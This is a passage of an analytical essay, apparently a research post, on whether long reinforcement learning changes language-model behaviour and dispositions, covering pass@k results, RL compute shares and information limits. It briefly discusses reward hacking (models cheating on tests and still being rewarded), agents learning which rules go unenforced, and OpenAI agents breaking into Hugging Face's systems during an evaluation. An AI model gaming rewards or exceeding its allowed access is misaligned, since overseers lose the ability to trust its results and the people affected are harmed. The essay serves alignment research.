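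A rise in pass@k is just as easy to overinterpret. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, pass@1024 goes from 0.1% to over 99.9%. The base model could already solve the problem, though very rarely, so the jump doesn't show a new ability. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability above zero, so any base model's pass@k would approach 100% with enough attempts. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%.

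Pass@k can therefore show whether correct answers became easier or harder to find within a given number of attempts, but not whether a behaviour was absent before training.

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1 and pass@1024 during the early training of Ring-Zero. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase, which would let both sides be right about different parts of a run. However, they think the reasoning patterns RL discovered had been dormant since pretraining, and they describe pretrained knowledge as a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve. So even their discovery phase is closer to elicitation than to NVIDIA's claim.

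In more recent work, the outcome depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics for 200 steps. The most common result was a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the Qwen model rarely succeeded, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The training data also mattered, since pass@k on one programming benchmark moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems.

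They also used another language model to sort the Qwen model's solutions by method. On average, RL reduced the number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search, which is faster. The base model may still be able to use binary search, since a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

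### How many successes does RL need?

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this uncertainty by creating all the pretraining data themselves. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works but another tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed.

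If 5% of locks have changed, one failure with the key raises the probability of a changed lock to 21%, and two failures raise it to 57%. A player with one attempt left should switch once the probability passes about 44%, so the best policy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer. The base models hedged much as the players in their data did, giving the hammer a 56% probability after two failures. GRPO without a KL penalty raised that probability to 77%. It also lowered the probability of switching after one failure, when switching was still a mistake, from 22% to 10%.

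The researchers then made timely switching rarer in the pretraining data. When it appeared in one in 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did, and RL made the hammer even less likely because it kept rewarding the key. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some but not all.

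The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. With about 10 such groups, a run had a 10% chance of learning to switch, rising to 50% with 35 groups and 90% with 80. No run had found the switch at one in 232, but with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as the expected number of groups predicted.

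For long runs on real language models, the important quantity is the number of groups. If a habit succeeds in a fraction q of attempts on every problem, a run with G groups of N attempts can expect

G × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

successful groups. ProRL's batches had 256 problems with 16 responses each for most of the training. For a habit that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 200 steps would give about 8 successful groups, and 3,000 steps would give about 120. By the toy model's standard, the short run would probably miss the habit and the long run would almost certainly learn it. The real threshold could be very different. The largest model in these experiments had 85 million parameters, changes such as a lower learning rate or a KL penalty raised the number of groups needed, and the researchers say the figure of 35 is specific to their setting.

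The count is also based on a fixed chance of success, but the policy's chance can grow on problems that a run repeats. When a run saw each problem eight times, the chance of a winning switch on those problems rose sixfold in 100 steps. Restarting from the base model erased this progress. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 trials learned to switch in one continuous run, but only 3 of 10 did when the researchers split the budget into eight fresh starts. ProRL's resets preserve the progress because they replace the reference model and leave the policy unchanged.

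### Reasoning from two tokens

The best recent evidence that RL brings out existing abilities comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, those tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for an RL-trained version of the same model. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RL-trained version, but didn't help with programming.

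The researchers chose the openings without looking at any correct answers. They took 20 openings that the base model was already fairly likely to write, had it answer 30 practice problems starting with each one, and picked the opening that led to answers that agreed with each other most often.

RL appears to find the same openings. In Olmo, it raised the probability of starting with the full stop and line breaks from 14% to 65%. The base and RL models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that. The base model matched the RL model's accuracy when it continued an opening the RL model had written. Training with the opening already fixed added little. This fits the earlier finding from *Sparse but Critical* that a few tokens can redirect a whole solution.

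Wang and colleagues also traced the effect to training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the mid-training. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37% accuracy on MATH-500, up from 2% without the replacement and nearly the same as starting with "Okay". The word itself matters little, as long as the model has learned to associate it with careful reasoning.

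These results count against the idea that RL taught Olmo to reason, but they are weaker evidence about long runs. In the researchers' RL runs, which lasted only 300 steps, fixing the opening helped as much as about 100 steps of training for Olmo and 50 for Qwen. An opening may capture most of what RL does early on but little of what it does by step 3,000.

According to Premise 4, a model's behaviour comes from pretraining text, most of it written by people. But some of the reasoning that RL brought out in Olmo came from text that other models had written for mid-training, although the "Okay" opening already improved accuracy before that stage. RL can therefore elicit behaviour that a model already had without that behaviour being especially human.

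### What either answer would mean for premise 4

If long RL only sharpens existing behaviour, premise 4 is still literally true. Everything the finished system does was possible for the starting model, so researchers could in principle find it there, but in practice they would often miss it. Someone who samples 10,000 responses from the starting model has about a 90% chance of never seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. If a long run makes that behaviour routine, researchers who missed it will be surprised, even though the starting model could already produce it.

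If long RL creates new behaviour, the premise fails for that behaviour, and evidence about the starting model may not apply to it at all. There is still little evidence that long RL does this. ProRL bases its claim on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with formatting problems, and other results that look like new behaviour could also come from RL making a rare existing behaviour much more common. But over thousands of steps, creating behaviour and amplifying it become hard to tell apart, because each amplification can build on the last.

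Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether a model can solve problems, but premise 4 is meant to support a conclusion about dispositions. A model could gain no new mathematical ability in 3,000 steps and still go from rarely cheating on tests to usually cheating. To check for that, researchers could estimate how likely the starting model was to behave as the finished one does, even when the behaviour is too rare to show up in samples. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate the probability of each rare action directly because their games offered a short list of valid actions. This is much harder with ordinary text, where a model can word the same cheating or deception in countless ways.

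## How much training compute now goes into reinforcement learning?

Premise 2 of the small-update argument is that RL is short and small compared with pretraining. Runs of thousands of steps aren't short, but they could still use little computing power, or compute, compared with pretraining. The published figures vary widely. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that its RL budget had passed 10% of the cost of pretraining. A few months later, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that post-training one of its models had taken more compute than pretraining it. The companies behind the most capable closed models don't appear to have published a comparable figure, but one outside estimate is that they use several times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

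### What developers have reported

Premise 2 was easy to defend in early 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* examined how much compute went into the stage that teaches a model to reason. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives a typical range of 10²³ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for this stage, compared with over 10²⁶ for the whole training of xAI's Grok 3. The reasoning stage therefore used about 1% or less of the compute of the largest training runs. But this compares different models, so it isn't RL's share of any one model's training compute, and some reasoning stages also included supervised fine-tuning.

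xAI claimed something very different for its next model in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, with over ten times as much compute as before. Reports of the launch give different baselines for the factor of ten. According to The Information, xAI used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World reported that Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, claimed ten times as much as for any rival model, although rivals mostly keep such figures secret.

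Neither comparison bears directly on premise 2, because neither involves pretraining. A slide from the launch presentation, read literally, shows Grok 4 using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but it's unclear what xAI was counting.

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, reports in its introduction that the post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, but its discussion of results gives the same figure for the RL budget alone. Both can be true, since RL is part of post-training. "Cost" could mean money or GPU time. DeepSeek also reports that performance kept improving as the RL budget grew, and expects that a larger budget could improve reasoning further.

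Other laboratories seem to have used less compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that post-training took around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models at the start of 2026. They think the share was probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They say Google did more post-training for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other laboratories. These are analysts' estimates, so they are less certain than a company's own figures.

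Cursor's figures are the highest any developer has given for a named model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) describes a coding model made by scaling RL "20x further" on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL had already used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute could therefore have risen from roughly Qwen's level to above 100% in one release.

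Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". If the remaining 15% is what Moonshot spent, Cursor's own training took 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot's.

Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (October 2026) reports that Reflection AI spent four weeks on RL for its coding model Beam, using about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or about 7 million GPU-hours. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and its scores were still rising when the run ended. Without a figure for pretraining, we can't say what share of Beam's total training compute this was.

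### GPU time and arithmetic

An RL run can do much less arithmetic than a pretraining run that uses the same number of GPUs for the same number of weeks, because generating text uses a GPU inefficiently. In pretraining, the whole document is available from the start, so the GPU can process all its tokens together. In RL, the model has to write each token before it can start on the next, and the GPU spends much of its time reading parameters and stored context from memory.

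Grok 4 shows how much this matters. An outside estimate, which someone posted on a discussion forum after the launch, put its pretraining at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The same estimate judged the inefficiency of generation from xAI's prices, which were five times as high for a token the model wrote as for one it read. If an hour of RL therefore does a fifth as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining on the same GPU, equal GPU time gives

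3 × 10²⁶ × 1/5 = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A change of unit alone could turn a claim that RL used as much compute as pretraining into a claim that it used 20% as much, or a sixth of the total.

The one-fifth figure is uncertain, partly because prices reflect what customers will pay as well as what a token costs to produce. The calculation also assumes that all RL time is spent generating tokens, but some is spent updating the model, which is as efficient as pretraining.

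A more careful estimate counts operations per token. If a model uses N parameters for each token, running it on one token takes about 2N operations. Pretraining on a token takes about 6N, because the calculation goes forwards and then backwards through the network. RL takes about 8N, because the model generates the token (2N) and then trains on it (6N). If each operation takes five times as long during generation as during training, an RL token uses as much GPU time as 16N operations of pretraining (5 × 2N + 6N). In the same GPU time, RL therefore performs half as many operations as pretraining, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

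Epoch's estimate for another model happens to give a similar ratio. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 140,000 H100 GPU-hours for its reasoning stage, which The Decoder puts at roughly 10²³ operations. That is about 200 trillion operations per second per GPU. Grok 4's estimated pretraining, spread over three months on 100,000 H100s, would have needed about 390 trillion per GPU. However, the Nemotron stage may have included supervised fine-tuning, which would raise its average because it needs no generation during training.

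The figure for Grok 4 could also be below a fifth. Many RL systems generate responses that they never train on, as DAPO does in its dynamic sampling. Generation can also be slower than the prices imply, especially for long responses. If generation took 20 times as long per operation as training, equal GPU time would mean that RL used only about 17% as many operations as pretraining, even if the model trained on every token it generated.

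Tasks that involve tools probably widen the gap. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows data from a million attempts in one day of RL at Microsoft AI. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and one turn, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A well-designed system lets the GPU work on other attempts while one waits for a program to run, but the system still has to store or recompute the waiting attempt's long context.

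For premise 2, operations are a better unit than GPU time, which rises when software is slow. But they still overstate how much RL trains the model, because a quarter of the 8N operations per token generate text without changing the parameters. Running the reference model for a KL penalty adds another 2N. None of these counts measures how far RL moves the model.

### What developers count on each side

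Composer 2.5's 85% is harder to interpret than Grok 4's parity. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining, to improve the model's knowledge and coding ability, followed by large-scale RL. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 also describes its methods for continued pretraining. The 85% therefore covers next-token training as well as RL, and Cursor's text doesn't give the proportions.

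If the other 15% is the original pretraining, RL used more compute than that pretraining as long as it took more than about 18% of Cursor's added compute. To exceed all the next-token training, including Cursor's own, RL would have needed about 59%. RL seems very likely to have passed the first threshold, given how much Cursor emphasises it. It plausibly passed the second too, but this is uncertain.

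Composer 1.5 is a cleaner case, because Cursor says it added continued pretraining only with Composer 2. But Cursor didn't name the base model for 1.5 or give its size, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute depends heavily on that size. For example, 10²⁴ operations of RL would be 200% of pretraining compute for a small model pretrained with 5 × 10²³ operations, but 1% for a model pretrained with 10²⁶.

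Starting from another developer's base model also lets a company use nearly its whole compute budget for later training. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. If Composer 2.5's total was 100 units, with 85 for later training, the new model's total is 1,000. Cursor could double later training to 170 units and its share would still fall to 17%, because Cursor would also have to do the pretraining. A lower percentage for the new model wouldn't mean that Cursor had cut back on RL.

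Some of DeepSeek's 10% may have gone into training models other than the one it released. For V3.2, DeepSeek used RL to train specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then wrote training data for the final model, which afterwards went through thousands of steps of RL itself. If the 10% includes the specialists' RL, that part reached the final model only through the examples they wrote. Learning from examples is more like pretraining in form, though what the examples teach came from RL.

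Lambert describes this use of specialists as a general pattern in 2026, in which developers train many separate models and combine them into one. Reflection followed a version of it for Beam, training a separate model for safety and alignment and then training one model to imitate both that model and the other. DeepSeek's denominator is also ambiguous. V3.2 began from an earlier base model and received another 944 billion tokens of continued pretraining while DeepSeek changed its architecture, and DeepSeek doesn't specify whether "pre-training cost" includes the continued pretraining.

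### The closed models of 2026

OpenAI has published few useful figures about its latest models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in the company's largest training run so far. The article doesn't break down the run into pretraining and RL.

OpenAI's decision to delay some RL runs during the summer shows how important these runs have become. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the delayed runs were for future versions of Astra, and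 that a large one restarted on 28 August.

Neither post gives the compute for the run or compares it with pretraining. A company's largest planned RL run could still be smaller than its pretraining. OpenAI was also cautious because of the run's risks, not its size. It considered frontier RL runs among its riskiest work because they can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

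The strongest indication that RL has overtaken pretraining is an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Pretraining's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

Even if the estimate is right, it covers two whole companies rather than a single model. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a base model, 50 units on RL for each of four releases, and 300 more on RL experiments and failed runs. Across the company, RL takes five times as much compute as pretraining. If each release starts again from the base model, its RL takes only half as much compute as pretraining. If each release continues from the one before, the fourth has received twice as much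 RL compute as pretraining compute. The ratios for a single release matter most for the small-update argument.

Successive releases apparently often share a base model. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* asserts, without giving a source, that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 share a base, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 do too. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI's earlier models, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, all used GPT-4o as their base, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training and RL.

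OpenAI has since published figures on how well its base models predict text before any RL, and they fit this account. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. They improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. If that took much more pretraining compute, RL's share of OpenAI's training compute could have fallen even while RL compute grew. But better data and methods could also explain the improvement, so we can't tell from these figures whether the share rose or fell.

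A company's RL budget also includes a good deal of computation that never updates the model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though this varies by workload. Lambert says developers now rely heavily on language models to grade tasks that a simple program can't check. Some of SemiAnalysis's 55% may therefore go into running monitors and graders.

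### Which developers does premise 2 still describe?

The table gives each figure as a percentage of pretraining. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because some cover all post-training, not just reinforcement learning, and the underlying measurements are in different units.

| Model or company | Later training relative to pretraining | Source of the figure | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
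| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel | Outside estimate |
| Qwen, January 2026 | About 5% | Kourabi and Patel | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | DeepSeek | Whether it includes the specialist models |
| Grok 4 | About 100% in GPU time, perhaps 20% to 50% in operations | xAI's slide and outside conversions | What xAI counted |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor | Size of the base model |
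| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Cursor's 85%, converted | How much of it was RL |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, end of 2026 | About 790% | SemiAnalysis | Covers whole companies |
| Beam and GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed | None | Everything except the hardware |

Premise 2 has failed most clearly for companies like Cursor, which specialise a base model for one kind of work. They can use more compute on later training than went into the base model, and at least one has done so. The premise fails less completely for xAI. On the conversions above, Grok 4 had perhaps a fifth to a half as many operations in RL as in pretraining, which is still far too much to call RL a minor final step.

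The premise that RL compute is small is still roughly right for DeepSeek-V3.2, if a tenth counts as small, and it fits the estimates for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro better. But these figures are from 2025 and early 2026, and the companies were already increasing RL compute or planning to. I think that by late 2026 the premise is more likely false than true for OpenAI and Anthropic, though I am inferring this from company-wide estimates. For RL to be a minor part of each model's training, SemiAnalysis's estimate would have to be badly wrong, or the companies would have to be spreading their RL compute over very many models and experiments.

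Premise 2 also still holds for most academic experiments on what RL does to a model. Many of them used small models or ran for only a few hundred steps. Even the RL run for NVIDIA's first ProRL model, which was long by the standards of published research, took only about as much GPU time as Beam's cluster uses in an hour and a half. Much of the evidence that RL changes models only slightly therefore comes from runs that used little RL compute.

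## Does more RL compute mean a larger change?

RL can use more compute than pretraining and still change the model less, because it gets far less information from each operation (premise 3 of the small-update argument). This gap widens as tasks get longer. But the amount of information in a training run doesn't limit how far the model's behaviour can move, and a change of character may need less information than a new skill. RL's share of compute is therefore weak evidence for either side.

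### One bit per episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a single response to a mathematics problem. A program that marks the attempt right or wrong gives the policy at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only if the policy succeeds half the time. For a success rate p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 99%, or of 1%, this comes to 0.08 bits, because the mark is nearly always the expected one.

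Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pretraining. GPT-3 and GPT-4 choose each token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11. A well-trained model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters, which can store about 30 trillion bits, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

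The marks from an RL run of ten million episodes fit in a 1.25-megabyte file. Someone with the starting model, the problems, the training code and its random seeds could use that file to reproduce the finished model, even with no way to check an answer. The file doesn't need to include the responses, however long they are, because the policy can generate them again.

The table compares this with pretraining that uses the same number of operations, based on Ord's figure of 3 bits per token and the earlier estimate that an RL token takes a third more operations than a pretraining token.

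| Tokens per episode | Tokens generated in ten million episodes | Most the marks can provide | Pretraining with the same operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 1.25 MB | 5 GB |
| 10,000 | 100 billion | 1.25 MB | 50 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 10 trillion | 1.25 MB | 5 TB |

Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable episode length for the first reasoning models. For newer agent tasks he guesses a million, based on tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. RL's share of compute can therefore rise while the information it provides falls. RL compute rose 57-fold relative to pretraining compute between DeepSeek-V3.2 (10%) and Composer 2.5 (570%), but if episodes also became a hundred times as long, the run would have fewer episodes and so fewer marks.

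Actual runs are small by this measure. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million episodes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Those episodes provide at most 0.67 megabytes of information. The 100 million attempts in Beam's RL run would provide only 12.5 megabytes if a program marked each one right or wrong.

The limit is looser if the reward gives partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. For mathematics, the limit can also be tighter than one bit per episode, because an answer key is enough to mark every episode. A key to 17,000 problems with answers from 0 to 999 is about 21 kilobytes. Training on those problems for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 can't provide more information than the key contains, but the extra 9,000 updates can still change the policy.

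### How little a change can take up

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) tests how much room a model needs to store what it learns. It freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and trains only those thin matrices. In its smallest standard form, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Thinking Machines Lab trained that model by RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, this gives at most about 320,000 bits of information, and LoRA performed as well as training the full model. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model, both methods led the model to backtrack and check its own work.

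Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W itself, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which all layers can share. With 13 of these numbers, stored in 26 bytes, RL without a KL penalty raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With 120 numbers it reached 95%. The GSM8K run had only about 90,000 episodes.

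Some of that gain may come from answer format, since the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before this training under the researchers' other evaluation setup. The harder benchmarks are better evidence. A separate run with 13 trained parameters raised the average score on six benchmarks from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55%. In the 13-parameter run, the AIME 2024 score rose from 3% to 16%. Morris and colleagues note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

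Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving competition problems, so the model must have had nearly all of the skill beforehand. This supports premise 4, that RL amplifies what is already there. It also means that the model's behavior changed more than the size of the update in bytes would suggest.

SFT did much worse with so few numbers, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to learn everything about a demonstration, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. In RL, features that don't affect the reward tend to cancel out over repeated samples.

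*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, gives a similar explanation for why RL can improve a model in as few as ten steps. It argues that most of the bits in pretraining concern details like the exact wording of a sentence, whereas every bit in RL concerns success at the task. As evidence, it says that repeated SFT on a model's own successful responses works less well than RL. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcing only correct responses did about as well as GRPO on a chemistry task.

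The post explains how RL can teach skills efficiently, but it sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong. If a program cheats on its tests and is marked "correct", that reward is just as precisely targeted as the reward for an honest solution.

### Why dispositions may need fewer bits than skills

Suppose a pretrained model could play any of a million characters with equal probability. Choosing one takes 20 bits. If RL made that choice permanent, the model would play that character on every prompt, and its KL divergence from the original could reach 13.8 nats per prompt. Learning a new language would take far more information, because the model would have to learn the grammar and vocabulary.

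Premise 3 is therefore a good reason to doubt that RL adds much new knowledge, but it gives little reason to think that dispositions stay the same, especially if the persona theory is right and the model already contains other characters. A defender of the small-update argument can fairly reply that the character RL selects still comes from human text. But evidence about how the model usually behaved before RL may no longer apply.

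RL can favour one character over another only if they earn different rewards. Checking multiplication, for example, gives little information about honesty if honest and dishonest characters multiply equally well. Tests that a program can pass by cheating favour some characters over others, which may be why Anthropic's experiment with cheating on coding tasks had such broad effects.

Another reply to the information argument is that the gradient reaches every generated token. One mark on a 10,000-token response changes the probabilities of all 10,000 tokens, through an update to billions of parameters. This is consistent with the one-bit limit, because the policy and its own response determine the possible updates, and the mark only selects one. But that bit can still make a large difference to the resulting model, because it decides whether to add or subtract a large update.

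This reply matters for dispositions because the update also affects habits that had no part in the success. Suppose four of eight responses open with an apology, and two of the eight are correct. If apologies have nothing to do with correctness, both correct responses will contain one about 21% of the time, and training will then make apologies more common. Neither will contain one equally often, which has the opposite effect, so the changes tend to cancel out over many groups. They won't cancel exactly, though, and more RL gives the policy more chances to drift without learning anything about the task. Training will consistently reinforce a habit that helps even slightly.

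The one-bit limit also assumes that the policy wrote everything in the episode. An agent that runs a program receives output it didn't write, so the file needed to reproduce the training would have to include that output as well as the final mark. The usual update trains the policy only on its own tokens, but those tokens depend on what the program returned. An agent may therefore learn facts about its tools that one bit could not convey. This mostly affects skills, though the same record can also show an agent which rules go unenforced. (Richer textual feedback can carry more information still.)

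Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits how broadly RL improves a model, but not how good the model gets at the tasks it is trained on. He gives the example of DeepMind's early game-playing agents, which became superhuman at individual games but usually got worse at one game when they trained on another. If he is right, heavy RL should have little benefit outside the tasks used in training.

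RL on mathematics problems can also change a model's performance on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems for about 1.6 million episodes each, with marks that carried at most 205 kilobytes of information per model. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. These side effects depended heavily on the starting model, so the amount of RL and the training problems would not have been enough to predict them.

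### What ScaleRL's curves measure

If RL compute predicted a model's scores accurately, it might seem to predict how much the model changes too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of how well it predicts scores, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

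R(C) is the pass rate after C units of compute on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With a B of 2, close to the value for the final recipe, a run makes half of its possible gain by C_mid, 80% by twice that compute and 94% by four times.

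Khatri and colleagues used their final recipe, ScaleRL, to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Neither ScaleRL's loss nor the baseline algorithm they started from has a KL penalty, and they say this matches reports of other large-scale training.

Several choices changed the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and two newer loss functions reached a higher ceiling than DAPO's. Larger batches and longer responses slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model also raised it, and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or whether to keep generating responses while the model updates, mostly affected efficiency.

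These effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling, and higher precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. A ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a different recipe may exceed it.

The curves predict pass rates on problems like those in training, not how far the policy moves from its starting model. After the pass rate levels off, the policy can still switch from one correct method to another or pick up a new habit in its explanations. Before then, a small change in the policy can produce a large gain in pass rate. The pass rate also doesn't reliably track ability on other tasks, since in runs with small batches it kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stalled.

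### Is there a ceiling at all?

Other researchers have described RL's gains with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C₀)

Unlike the sigmoid, the logarithmic law has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to two runs of their Qwen model up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic law, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both laws predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

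They also explain mathematically why both laws fit. In a simplified model of RL, training moves probability from methods that fail to methods that work, and over a short enough stretch either formula closely approximates the resulting rise in score. A good fit to part of a run is therefore poor evidence about whether the score will level off. Because the derivation depends on the combined probability of all the working methods, two policies could follow the same curve while assigning high probability to quite different methods.

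### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL compute has to increase 10,000-fold to improve a model as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer. He based this on two charts OpenAI published with o1. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

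Taken literally, those readings give a factor of about 4,000. Ord treats the RL line as half as steep, which gives 10,000. A later chart covering o1 and o3 fits his figure better, since scores rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. He also found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same score on two benchmarks, which fits his estimate if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute. This second comparison is weak support, because he inferred GPT-5's RL compute from the pattern he was testing.

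Ord then combined his rule with older estimates of how inference compares with pretraining. He concluded that matching the jump between two GPT generations would take about a million times more RL compute, which he considered infeasible in late 2025. His estimate assumes that RL methods stay about as efficient as they were for o1 and o3.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions that assumption and recommends taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt". The estimate rests on a few points read off charts, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of the cost. Epoch AI also notes that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale. If OpenAI's RL line became twice as steep, Ord's figure would fall from 10,000 to 100.

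Both sides are discussing improvement per unit of compute, which can be low even when the model changes a lot. Ord argues that RL helped early reasoning models mainly by letting them make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one comparison of two Claude models. At the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better than the model it probably came from. But a model that writes 30 times as much before it answers behaves very differently, whatever its score.

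### What to measure alongside compute

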